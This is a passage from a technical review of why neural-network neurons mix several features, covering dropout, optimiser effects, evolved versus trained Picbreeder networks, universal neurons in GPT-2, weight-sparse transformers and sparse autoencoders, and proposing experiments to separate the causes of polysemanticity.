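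Redundancy doesn't require mixing if there are spare neurons, because several monosemantic neurons can carry copies of the same feature. A simple calculation shows when copies are good enough. Suppose the neurons are linear, the features are uncorrelated with mean 0, and the outputs are correct on average. If training multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − D), as is common, dropout increases the squared error by

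(D / (1 − D)) Σ_j |v_j|^2 avg(h_j^2)

where h_j is the activation of neuron j and v_j its vector of output weights. This cost is lowest when every neuron contributes equally. Leaving out the factor D/(1 − D), the lowest possible costs are:

| Features | Neurons | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of equal strength | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two of equal strength | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Two of equal strength | 4 | 1 | 1 |
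| One three times as strong as the other | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Mixing helps when the neurons can't be divided evenly among the features. With two features and three neurons, separate neurons give one feature two copies and the other only one, whereas a mixture can use all three neurons equally. The advantage shrinks as the layer gets wider, to about 0.01% for two equally strong features and 101 neurons.

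The result can reverse when activations can't be negative, because the average squared activation then includes the offset. In the example with all four corners, the penalty is 4 for separate neurons and 6 for rotated ones, just as with an L2 penalty. Dropout may therefore favour redundancy more reliably than it favours polysemantic neurons.

### Why noise and dropout seem to disagree

Bricken and colleagues added noise to the inputs or before a layer, where a ReLU neuron can use a negative bias to filter out small disturbances. Dropout erases the neuron's activation itself, which no bias can restore, so the network has to store the information somewhere else.

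Input noise and dropout act differently when a neuron is replaced with two identical copies, each with half the output weight. Both copies receive the same input noise, so the noise in the output doesn't change. Dropout erases the copies independently, so its penalty falls by half. A layer with several sparse, monosemantic copies of each feature could therefore cope well with both input noise and dropout, and the two results don't contradict each other.

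The tasks and measurements also differ. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied shallow networks with many neurons and measured how often neurons were active. Marshall and Kirchner used a deep image autoencoder and measured how activity was distributed across directions. Neither paper compares input noise with dropout in a single network that has known features and at least as many neurons as features. It is untested whether dropout would produce mixed neurons or monosemantic copies in such a network.

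### Optimisers and the choice of axes

An optimiser can treat the neuron directions differently from other directions even without penalties or noise. Plain gradient descent doesn't do this in a linear hidden layer, because rotating the layer at initialisation rotates every later step in the same way.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, all weights with a nonzero gradient therefore move by about the same amount. If the gradient for two neurons' weights is (0.6, 0.8), Adam moves both equally instead of following the gradient. If one axis pointed along the gradient, the gradient would be (1, 0), and Adam would follow it exactly. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, which makes the neurons a privileged basis.

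Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It keeps the singular directions of each update but makes all the nonzero singular values equal. Rotating the hidden layer rotates this update too, so Muon's basic step doesn't favour the neurons over other axes. These symmetries show whether an optimiser can treat neurons differently from other axes, but not whether it will make them monosemantic.

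Bricken and colleagues saw related differences in their noisy networks. On the image descriptions, stochastic gradient descent (which uses a batch of examples for each step) could reach a solution with about half the neurons active if the learning rate was low and the batch was large. On raw pixels, the networks became sparse with every optimiser. Long training with Adam also made some neurons permanently inactive without changing the loss. Bricken and colleagues suspect that Adam keeps adjusting inactive neurons using outdated averages of their gradients. If enough neurons stop working, a layer that started with one neuron per feature can end up with fewer working neurons than features, and crowding could then help cause the remaining mixing.

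## Evidence from trained networks

Outside toy models, nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so a shortage of dimensions could explain almost any mixing. The best workaround so far has been to study a task for which an unmixed network already exists and check whether training produces a similar one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows everything the neuron responds to.

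The unmixed networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and combined the networks that generated the parents to make the next 15 pictures. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. There was no target picture, but visitors eventually found a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among thousands of others.

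Evolved networks have irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues converted them into ordinary layered networks that perform exactly the same computation. They then kept the layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the networks by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved pictures. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's image of a skull looked the same as the original.

The hidden layers are very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and distinct neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network doesn't represent the two sides as symmetric until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without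 affecting the rest of the apple, whereas in the trained one, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents the same information several times in disconnected pieces, as it does for the two halves of the skull. It is entangled because changing one property of the picture also changes others. Only entanglement is feature mixing in the sense used here. Fracturing is closer to the opposite, since it spreads one feature over several sets of neurons.

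A shortage of neurons can't have forced this mixing, because the evolved weights fit into the same layers and draw the picture perfectly. The published training procedure includes no weight decay or dropout, and each step used every pixel, so random batches can't be responsible either. The remaining possible causes are the random starting weights and gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues used one standard initialisation and didn't vary its scale, so it's unclear whether the disorder was left over from the starting weights or developed during training.

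Kumar and colleagues also considered whether the trained network might look orderly along axes other than the neurons. Plotting the principal components (the directions in which a layer's activations vary most) made the hidden layers look only slightly more organised. Changing weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, still distorted the trained network's skull image and changed the evolved network's in meaningful ways. The choice of axes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the networks, although nobody can try every possible set. The comparison also relies on visual judgement, since the researchers didn't count the features that each neuron responds to.

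Networks with only ReLU neurons showed similar disorder. A shortage of neurons is harder to rule out as the cause there, because the evolved networks use functions such as sines and Gaussians, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly with the same number of neurons.

### More than a difference in optimiser

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using evolution instead of gradient descent, because other things differed too. People chose which pictures to keep during evolution, and people like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. NEAT also began with small networks and added to them, while gradient descent began with random weights on every connection of a full-sized network. Finally, the target picture came from an orderly network, so an orderly solution was certain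 to exist, which might not be true of a picture from another source.

Using the same wiring for both methods would have removed one of these differences. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the original, irregular networks with gradient descent, but all three runs got stuck before they could reproduce the skull.

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder, to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. The experiment supports their suggestion only indirectly, because a larger network doesn't necessarily mix features more.

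The skull comparison is still the clearest demonstration outside the usual toy models that a network can mix features even when its layers have room to keep them separate. It is much weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the mixing. Kumar and colleagues say that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid it, and that evolutionary algorithms with a fixed objective probably produce it too.

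### Neurons that reappear in other training runs

Repeating a training run with different random initial weights shows how much initialisation matters. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* with five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, keeping the architecture and training data the same across copies of each model.

They ran the copies on 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and searched for pairs of neurons, one in each copy, whose activations were strongly correlated. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copy. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

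Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium network were universal. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. They were rarely active and tended to have large negative biases, like the monosemantic neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues.

The inputs to the other neurons, before the activation function, typically had a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. Mixing many features could produce this. If a neuron adds up q independent features of equal strength, each with kurtosis K, the sum has a kurtosis of

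3 + (K − 3)/q

For K = 18, a neuron with one feature has a kurtosis of 18, one with ten features has 4.5, and one with 100 has 3.15. But a value near 3 doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because a single normally distributed feature would give the same result.

Crowding, like the random start, can produce different neurons in each run, so the small number of universal neurons does not show that the random start causes most of the mixing. In the crowded toy model of Guo and colleagues, the features were interchangeable, so chance determined which ones the network dropped. Two networks could also represent the same features with the same overlaps but along different axes, and a search for matching neurons would miss this.

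The universal neurons are harder to attribute to chance. The strength of their best match differed by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar copies, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all of them. The data and the architecture must therefore have strongly favoured these neurons.

### Changes during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same approach to follow five GPT2-small networks through training. They compared the networks at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, on 5 million tokens. The percentage of universal neurons depended on how far the correlation had to exceed the baseline:

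| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Most universal neurons had therefore formed in the first quarter of training, and training for three times as long added only about one percentage point at the middle threshold. The choice of threshold mattered much more than the additional training.

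If universal neurons are mostly monosemantic, these results suggest that long training does little to separate features in GPT2-small. But Nandan and colleagues measured similarity between networks rather than polysemanticity, and a neuron could lose one of its two features without coming to resemble any neuron in another network. In the modular addition experiments, researchers could track individual frequencies inside each neuron, and the mixing decreased after the network had fitted its training data. They have no comparable list of features to track in language models.

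The study has no checkpoints from the first quarter of training, so it also can't show how the mixing began. Chance collisions, early alignment and leftover random weights would all be easiest to detect in that period.

### Why larger models still mix features

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine image models by asking people to recognise which images would strongly activate a given unit. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets.

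Size had no simple benefit in the language models Gurnee and colleagues studied either. In GPT2-small, 4.16% of the neurons (roughly 1,500) were universal, compared with about 1.3% (1,253) in GPT2-medium, which has more than twice as many neurons. But size doesn't explain the difference, because the share was only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is about as large as GPT2-small.

Even if crowding causes mixing, a larger model may mix features just as much, because it can also represent more features, including rare ones that a smaller model ignores. Suppose a layer grows from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons while the number of features it represents grows from 10,000 to 100,000. The lower bound on the largest overlap between feature directions falls from 0.03 to just under 0.01, so interference can decrease and the model can perform better. But there are still ten features for every neuron, and the neurons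 are no less polysemantic.

Chance collisions lead to a similar prediction. In the one-hot autoencoder, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is n^2/(4m). If there are always half as many features as neurons, this is one neuron in 16 at any width. Researchers therefore can't distinguish crowding from collisions by scaling up a real model unless they know how the number of features changes with its size. This also limits what they can conclude from the image models, which also differed in training procedure and architecture.

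### Transformers with very few connections

Forcing most of a network's weights to be zero changes its neurons more directly than making the network larger. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) this way on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, starting with all the weights and gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

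To find out how the models worked, Gao and colleagues designed 20 simple tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and other units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the model severely damaged performance on the task.

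The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing mark.

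Smaller circuits are only indirect evidence of fewer features per neuron. Ten neurons reading from ten inputs have 100 connections if the weights are dense, but might have only 20 if the weights are sparse. Because circuit size is measured in connections, sparse weights could account for part of the reduction even if the neurons were equally mixed. The inspected neurons are better evidence. Some were monosemantic on the whole training distribution as well as on the task, but others were not. In more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models.

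### What sparsity cost and how width helped

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models with similar abilities. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

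When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. This would be expected if the narrower model had been too crowded. But doubling the number of neurons without adding nonzero weights also halves the average number of connections per neuron, and a neuron with fewer inputs has fewer opportunities to combine features, whether or not the layer was crowded. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of extra room from the effect of fewer connections.

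Sparse weights also create a strong privileged basis. Rotating a hidden layer may carry no penalty in a dense network, but in a sparse one it would usually turn many zero weights into nonzero ones. If some of the mixing in dense models comes from features that don't line up with the neurons, sparsity would reduce it without adding dimensions. The limit on active neurons may also have helped. Gao and colleagues found that a moderate limit improved the trade-off, while a very strict one made it worse.

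They give two possible reasons for the mixing that remains. The first is that the sparse models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while sparse autoencoders can have millions. Many neurons in the sparse models were also permanently inactive, so the usable width was smaller than the nominal width. The second is that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may work better than complete separation. Neither has been ruled out.

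A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested four models: Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had understandable roles, far more than in the dense ones. This supports the idea that sparse models are less tangled. But it has the same limitation, because sparsity changes both the number of connections and the choice of axes.

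Some evidence suggests that dense models contain the same features as sparse ones, in a less readable form. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of a dense model. They changed the unit that represents quotation mark type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons at the end of code lines had a weaker effect. If these results generalise, the dense model has a usable direction for such a feature even when no single neuron represents it. They don't show whether that direction overlaps with others or is merely rotated away from the neurons.

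### Words with several meanings

Researchers studying real models also have to decide when two inputs count as different features. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers looks polysemantic if the features are meanings, but it could be a monosemantic neuron for the word itself.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) selected 407 words with several meanings and compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

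To express the effect as a ratio, they divide the difference between these two similarities by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. A ratio of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, while a positive ratio means the word contributes more. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the later ones.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this effect doesn't come only from the models' input, but their own baseline doesn't support that well. They would count a ratio above that of the raw input vectors as evidence for their claim. The input ratios range from 0.71 to 0.88 across models, and most layers of GPT-2 are below them. A simpler reading is that each word enters the model with a strong signal for its identity, which fades as later layers compute its meaning.

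Correcting for repeated words changes the classification of relatively few neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons seem polysemantic shared a word, but they used only inputs containing words with several meanings. After they adjusted the polysemanticity scores in GPT-2, about 10% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They describe this as a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. Repeated words therefore inflate the scores, but so far no evidence shows that they account for most of the apparent mixing.

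Using broader categories can cause similar confusion. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for more than one category. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of these neurons. Two random selections would share only 30%, but the excess needn't come from mixing features. A neuron that responds only to films could be strongly active for both categories, and some neurons may activate strongly on almost any text.

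### Sparse autoencoders as a measuring instrument

Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to find a layer's features automatically, then count them, compare the number with the layer's width and see which features share a neuron. This works only if the autoencoder finds the features that the network actually uses.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the active autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M responded similarly to different meanings of the same word. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result, so a lack of dictionary space probably isn't the reason. But these features don't necessarily detect particular words. One of them responded similarly to the different meanings of each of 232 words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but no single word form could explain such a wide response, so it may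 represent something much more general, or several things at once.

The usual tests of autoencoder quality may not reveal such failures. Researchers often check how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active, or how the network's output changes when they alter the activations along the feature's direction. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in 2026 whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

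Random directions are unlikely to match a network's own features closely. In GPT2-small, where the vectors passed between layers have 768 entries, the best of 32,000 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with any given feature direction. If a dictionary of such directions can score well, a high score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Trained autoencoders may still find real features, because two dictionaries can score similarly on a test but differ in ways it doesn't measure.

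Researchers choose the number of features in the dictionary before training, so it doesn't measure n. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several. A dictionary of 32,000 features for a layer with 3,072 neurons may suggest about ten features per neuron, but that ratio partly reflects the size of the dictionary.

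## Experiments that separate the causes

Different causes can produce the same polysemantic neurons, and *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open how to tell chance collisions from sharing forced by a shortage of neurons. In a network with known features, researchers can change one condition at a time and measure how the mixing changes, which should differ depending on the cause. Eight such experiments could help. Researchers have run some of them at least in part, and the rest are proposals that follow from the mechanisms.

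| Change | Too few dimensions | Chance collisions | Large initial weights | Small weight norm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | Mixing ends once there is room | Shared neurons fall as 1/m | Nearly all neurons stay mixed | Targets matter, width doesn't | Run in toy models |
| Use a new random seed | Pairs that the data favour recur | New pairs each time | New mixtures each time | The same groups recur | Partly run |
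| Start unmixed | Training mixes the features | Features stay separate | Features stay separate | Features merge if the targets allow it | Run with m below n |
| Edit the initial weights | Amount of mixing hardly changes | The edited pairs change | Final weights follow the edit | Groups hardly change | Partly run |
| Shrink all the initial weights | Little change | Little change | The random mixture disappears | Merging becomes more complete | Partly run |
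| Remove the penalty after the fit | Mixing remains | Mixing remains | No change | Features separate only if that improves the fit | Partly run |
| Make features occur together more often | They overlap less | Fewer shared neurons | Little change | No change if their effects add up | Partly run |
| Refine the labels | Mixing may increase | Little change | Little change | Features separate | Run |

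Each prediction assumes that only one cause is at work. If several are, one change may remove only part of the mixing.

### Widening the layer

Suppose researchers train the one-hot autoencoder with 256 features at five widths and change nothing else. The causes predict these numbers of polysemantic neurons:

| Neurons (m) | Chance collisions | Too few dimensions | Too few dimensions, if there are really 1,000 features | Large initial weights |
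|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0 | many | nearly 256 |
| 512 | 32 | 0 | many | nearly 512 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0 | 0 | nearly 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0 | 0 | nearly 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0 | 0 | nearly 4,096 |

The collision numbers come from the formula n^2/(4m). A preference for a small weight norm doesn't predict a particular trend with width, because the targets determine whether it favours mixed or separate neurons.

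The way mixing changes with width is more informative than a count at any single width. Mixing caused by a shortage of dimensions ends at some width, while chance collisions have no such threshold and halve each time the width doubles. The sweep by Lecomte's group covered the relevant widths, and its results followed the collision trend.

In wide layers, researchers need several runs to see the trend. If collisions are roughly independent, the number of shared neurons in a 4,096-neuron layer varies by about two from run to run, so a single count of two or six would be unsurprising. Ten runs should produce about 40 shared neurons in total, give or take six.

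Miscounting the features can make the comparison misleading. If the data contain 512 features instead of 256, chance collisions should be four times as common. If they contain 1,000, neurons at a width of 512 may be polysemantic because there are more features than neurons.

### Repeating the run with a new seed

The next test is whether the same features share neurons in every run. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula predicts that about 64 of the 32,640 possible pairs of features will share a neuron. Two runs with independent random starts would have about 0.13 of these pairs in common by chance, on average. Even three repeated pairs would be strong evidence that something other than chance affects which features share neurons.

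This comparison works only if the data favour combining some pairs of features over others. If all features are interchangeable, a network with too little capacity will also combine them differently in each run. A better dataset would contain some pairs that never occur together and others that often do.

A stable total amount of mixing is weak evidence about its cause, because chance collisions between features would also produce a similar total in each run. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on data from 25 clusters. Across three runs, they kept the data fixed and changed only the initial weights and the random selection of training batches. In their ReLU networks, 15.7% of the active neurons specialised in one cluster, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

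A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. To separate the two, researchers could keep the initial weights and reshuffle only the examples. If collisions between features at the start cause the sharing, most of the same pairs of features should recur. If the pairs change as much as they do with new weights, randomness during training must matter too.

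Gurnee and colleagues partly ran this test when they compared GPT-2 models. They matched neurons by their activations but had no list of known features, so they couldn't check whether the same pairs of features shared a neuron in each model.

### Editing the initial weights

The most direct test of chance collisions is to cause or prevent a particular one. Suppose features 3 and 17 both start with their largest weight on neuron 40 and still share it after training. Researchers could return to the initial weights, swap feature 17's weight on neuron 40 with its weight on a neuron that ended up idle, and train again. The swap only reorders the numbers in feature 17's vector, so the vector's length and the initialisation scale stay the same.

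If the initial collision caused the sharing, features 3 and 17 should now end up on different neurons, while most other pairs stay as they were. The reverse swap should make two previously separate features share a neuron, provided their weights on it have opposite signs. In a crowded layer, separating one pair would usually force another to form.

This experiment is a proposal. Jermyn and colleagues made a cruder edit by using negative starting biases, which changed every neuron at once and didn't target particular collisions.

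Starting with perpendicular feature directions wouldn't test the mechanism properly either. The directions (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5, 0.5) are perpendicular, yet both features have their largest weight on neuron 1, with opposite signs. The one-hot autoencoder keeps this kind of collision. To prevent collisions, researchers have to give each feature a different strongest neuron.

### Starting from an unmixed solution

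If training mixes features because mixing lowers the loss, it should also mix features that start out separate. To test this in a toy model, researchers can build an unmixed network by hand, add a little noise to every weight and continue training. They should also repeat the test starting from a mixed network. If both networks keep their arrangement, both arrangements are stable, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

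The noise matters because a ReLU neuron can start to merge a second feature only if its weight on that feature is at least slightly positive. Testing only one small perturbation could therefore miss mixing that another would reveal.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* trains a sparse autoencoder with three units, at most two of which can be active at once, on data containing four concepts, each present in 20% of the inputs. The units start out nearly monosemantic, then rotate into mixtures as training reduces the reconstruction error. A monosemantic autoencoder has to leave out one of the four concepts, so its average squared error is at least 0.2 if the concepts have directions of length 1. The mixed units have a lower error than any monosemantic arrangement with the same number of active units.

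Training therefore mixed a solution that began unmixed, but there were fewer units than concepts. Repeating the experiment with four or more units would show whether training still mixes the concepts when each could have its own unit.

For trained networks, researchers need another way to start with unmixed features. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes one for image classifiers, whose channels play the role of neurons. The method replaces a channel that is relevant to two classes with three channels, one for each class and one for whatever remains, so the network's output doesn't change. Resuming training would show whether the separated channels mix again. Researchers would also have to check the third channel, which can still contain a mixture. Because the procedure widens the layer, they would need a control network with two extra channels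 but no separation.

*DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into parts for different concepts. The parts' values add up to the neuron's value before its activation function, so turning them into separate ReLU neurons can change the output. If two parts have values of 2 and −1, the original neuron applies ReLU to their sum and outputs 1, but separate neurons would output 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Researchers would then have to retrain the network, and the retraining could itself mix the features.

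The evolved skull network of Kumar and colleagues would be another good starting point, because it is orderly and already produces its image perfectly. Adding a little noise and then training it further would show whether gradient descent preserves order that it didn't have to find.

### Comparing the full loss

A network that mixes features may have found the best solution or become stuck in a worse one. To find out which, researchers can compare its loss with that of a network that doesn't mix them. The loss has to include every penalty used in training, because the two networks' errors on the training data may be almost identical.

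Suppose a network has 16 one-hot features as input and a single output that should be 1 for each of them. The loss is half the squared error plus 0.01 times a weight penalty. To compute the penalty, we multiply the norm of each neuron's incoming weights by the size of its output weight, then sum over neurons. With one neuron per feature, the lowest possible loss is 0.159, of which 0.0008 is error on the data. With one neuron shared by all 16 features, it is 0.040, of which 0.00005 is error. Both networks fit the data almost perfectly, but the loss is four times as high with separate neurons.

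The one-hot autoencoder is different. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of the inputs and the L1 penalty has strength 0.01. If they never occur together, giving them opposite signs on one neuron costs the same as giving them separate neurons. If they occur together on 1% of the inputs, the shared neuron's activation is zero on those inputs and both outputs are wrong. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the losses are:

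| Task | Loss with separate neurons | Loss with a shared neuron | If training ends with a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 features, one output, equal targets | 0.159 | 0.040 | It found the preferred solution |
| Two features that never occur together | 0.002 | 0.002 | The loss doesn't favour either |
| Two features that occur together on 1% of inputs | 0.002 | 0.022 | It is stuck in a worse solution |

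In the middle case, something outside the loss must cause the mixing, such as the starting weights, noise during training or the implicit bias of gradient descent.

A fair comparison between a mixed and an unmixed network requires optimising both. Researchers can prevent mixing in the second network by fixing the unwanted weights at zero while they train the rest. If the unmixed network then has the lower loss, the mixed one can't be the best solution. If it has a higher loss, researchers may have chosen a poor unmixed arrangement, and they would need to try others before concluding that the loss favours mixing.

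The effect of mixing features on the loss can depend on the task. In experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic and polysemantic networks had similar losses when they had to recover features, but the polysemantic networks got stuck in worse solutions when they had to compute absolute values.

### Changing only the initialisation scale

If mixing is left over from the random start, it should disappear as the initial weights get smaller. Researchers can test this by drawing one set of random weights and multiplying the whole set by a different constant for each network. The initial output should be zero at every scale, so that every network starts with the same error.

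Comparing each neuron's final weights with its initial ones helps show where a mixture of features came from, which a count of polysemantic neurons can't do because small initial weights can also lead to merging through early alignment. If the initial and final weights point in nearly the same direction, the mixture is left over from the start. If the direction has changed and the neuron is still mixed, training created a new mixture. In Li and colleagues' synthetic experiments, for example, the initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.00001, so the averaged features the networks learned can't be remnants of the random start.

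Chance collisions should depend little on the scale of the initial weights. Multiplying all of a feature's weights by the same constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the same neuron should come to represent that feature. This no longer holds if the weights are so small that the L1 penalty shrinks all of them to zero.

Earlier experiments varied the scale of the initial weights to study how much features change and how well networks generalise. A natural extension is to count polysemantic neurons as well. This experiment should run without weight decay, which gradually erases differences in scale. The learning rate should also be chosen with the scale in mind, because networks with large initial weights become unstable at rates that suit small weights, while those with tiny weights can spend a long time on a plateau.

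With some activation functions, changing the scale also changes the shape of the function that each neuron computes. Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by ten just multiplies its output by ten, but GELU has a bend of fixed size. Jermyn and colleagues found that starting biases near −1 worked best for GELU networks, and that the initial weights had to be small enough to keep the starting activations well below this size.

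### Removing a penalty after the fit

A penalty may be necessary for mixing to develop but not for it to persist. Researchers can test this by training a network with the penalty until the network stops changing, then removing the penalty and training further.

If the features separate after the penalty is removed, the penalty was keeping them mixed, and separating them must reduce the remaining error. If they stay mixed, the penalty may still have caused the mixing. In the one-hot autoencoder, for example, nothing would push apart two features in a benign collision. Removing the penalty at several earlier points in training would show when the mixing becomes permanent.

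Researchers should measure the angles between features as well as the neurons' responses, because removing an L1 penalty from a linear layer also removes its privileged basis. Noise can then slowly rotate all the features together, which makes the neurons more polysemantic without making the features overlap more.

With cross-entropy loss, removing weight decay doesn't remove every preference for a small norm, because gradient descent still favours large margins.

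Jermyn and colleagues trained networks that remained highly monosemantic after bias decay ended, although the decay had helped to separate features. The corresponding test, removing a penalty that causes mixing to see whether the mixing persists, has only been proposed.

### Changing how often features occur together

Chance collisions are harmless when features never occur together. Making features more frequent raises the number of active features per input, but it also makes each feature appear in more training examples, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

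Jermyn and colleagues found that their networks were most monosemantic when each feature was present in about one of every 32 inputs. More frequent features made the compressed input too crowded. When features were rarer, the networks also became more polysemantic, because they learned more slowly and the negative starting biases had mostly decayed before the features emerged. Slowing the decay restored much of the monosemanticity. Someone who looked only at the final networks might have concluded that rare features are inherently more likely to share neurons.

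A cleaner design keeps each feature's frequency constant and changes only how often pairs occur together. Two features that are each active on 10% of inputs can occur together on 0% to 10% of inputs, and the rate is 1% if they are independent. In the autoencoder, sharing a neuron with opposite signs raises the loss by roughly twice the rate of co-occurrence, or 0.02 at independence. Researchers could then measure how large this increase has to be before training separates the features, and whether a stronger L1 penalty raises that threshold.

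### Refining the labels

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the targets cause mixing. They replaced class labels with cluster labels, and the features that the network had averaged together separated. Their synthetic experiment had ten clusters and ten neurons, so each cluster could have had its own neuron even with the class labels.

However, the networks differed in their fixed output weights as well as their labels. Every positive neuron in the two-class network contributed to the score for the whole positive class, whereas each neuron in the ten-class network contributed only to the output for one cluster. The ten-class wiring therefore assigned each neuron to a cluster, so it's unclear how much effect the finer labels would have had alone.

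Researchers could avoid this by using the same outputs and trainable output weights in both conditions. Suppose there are 16 one-hot features and 16 outputs. In the coarse version, every output should be 1 for every feature. The total weight penalty is then 64 if each feature has its own neuron, compared with 16 for a single merged neuron. In the fine version, output i should be 1 only for feature i, and separate neurons have the lowest possible penalty, 16. Only the targets differ, yet under the norm argument the features should merge completely in the coarse version and separate completely in the fine one.

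The number of outputs doesn't by itself determine whether neurons specialise. The networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues had a single output and no cluster labels, yet many neurons specialised. The correct output depended on a different input variable in each cluster, so a network that ignored the clusters would have made large errors. Coarse labels lead to merging only if the network can treat the features alike.

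### Learning rates, training time and activation functions

Changing the width of a layer can change the effective speed of training. If an output sums m neurons with activations of similar size, one gradient step on the output weights changes the output by an amount proportional to m. At the same learning rate, a step therefore has 16 times the effect in a layer of 4,096 neurons as in a layer of 256. Reducing the rate for wider layers can offset this, but then the networks differ in learning rate as well as width. In the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone made a large difference to the number of monosemantic neurons. Running the width sweep once with a fixed rate and once with a rate that falls as width grows would show whether the trend depends on this choice.

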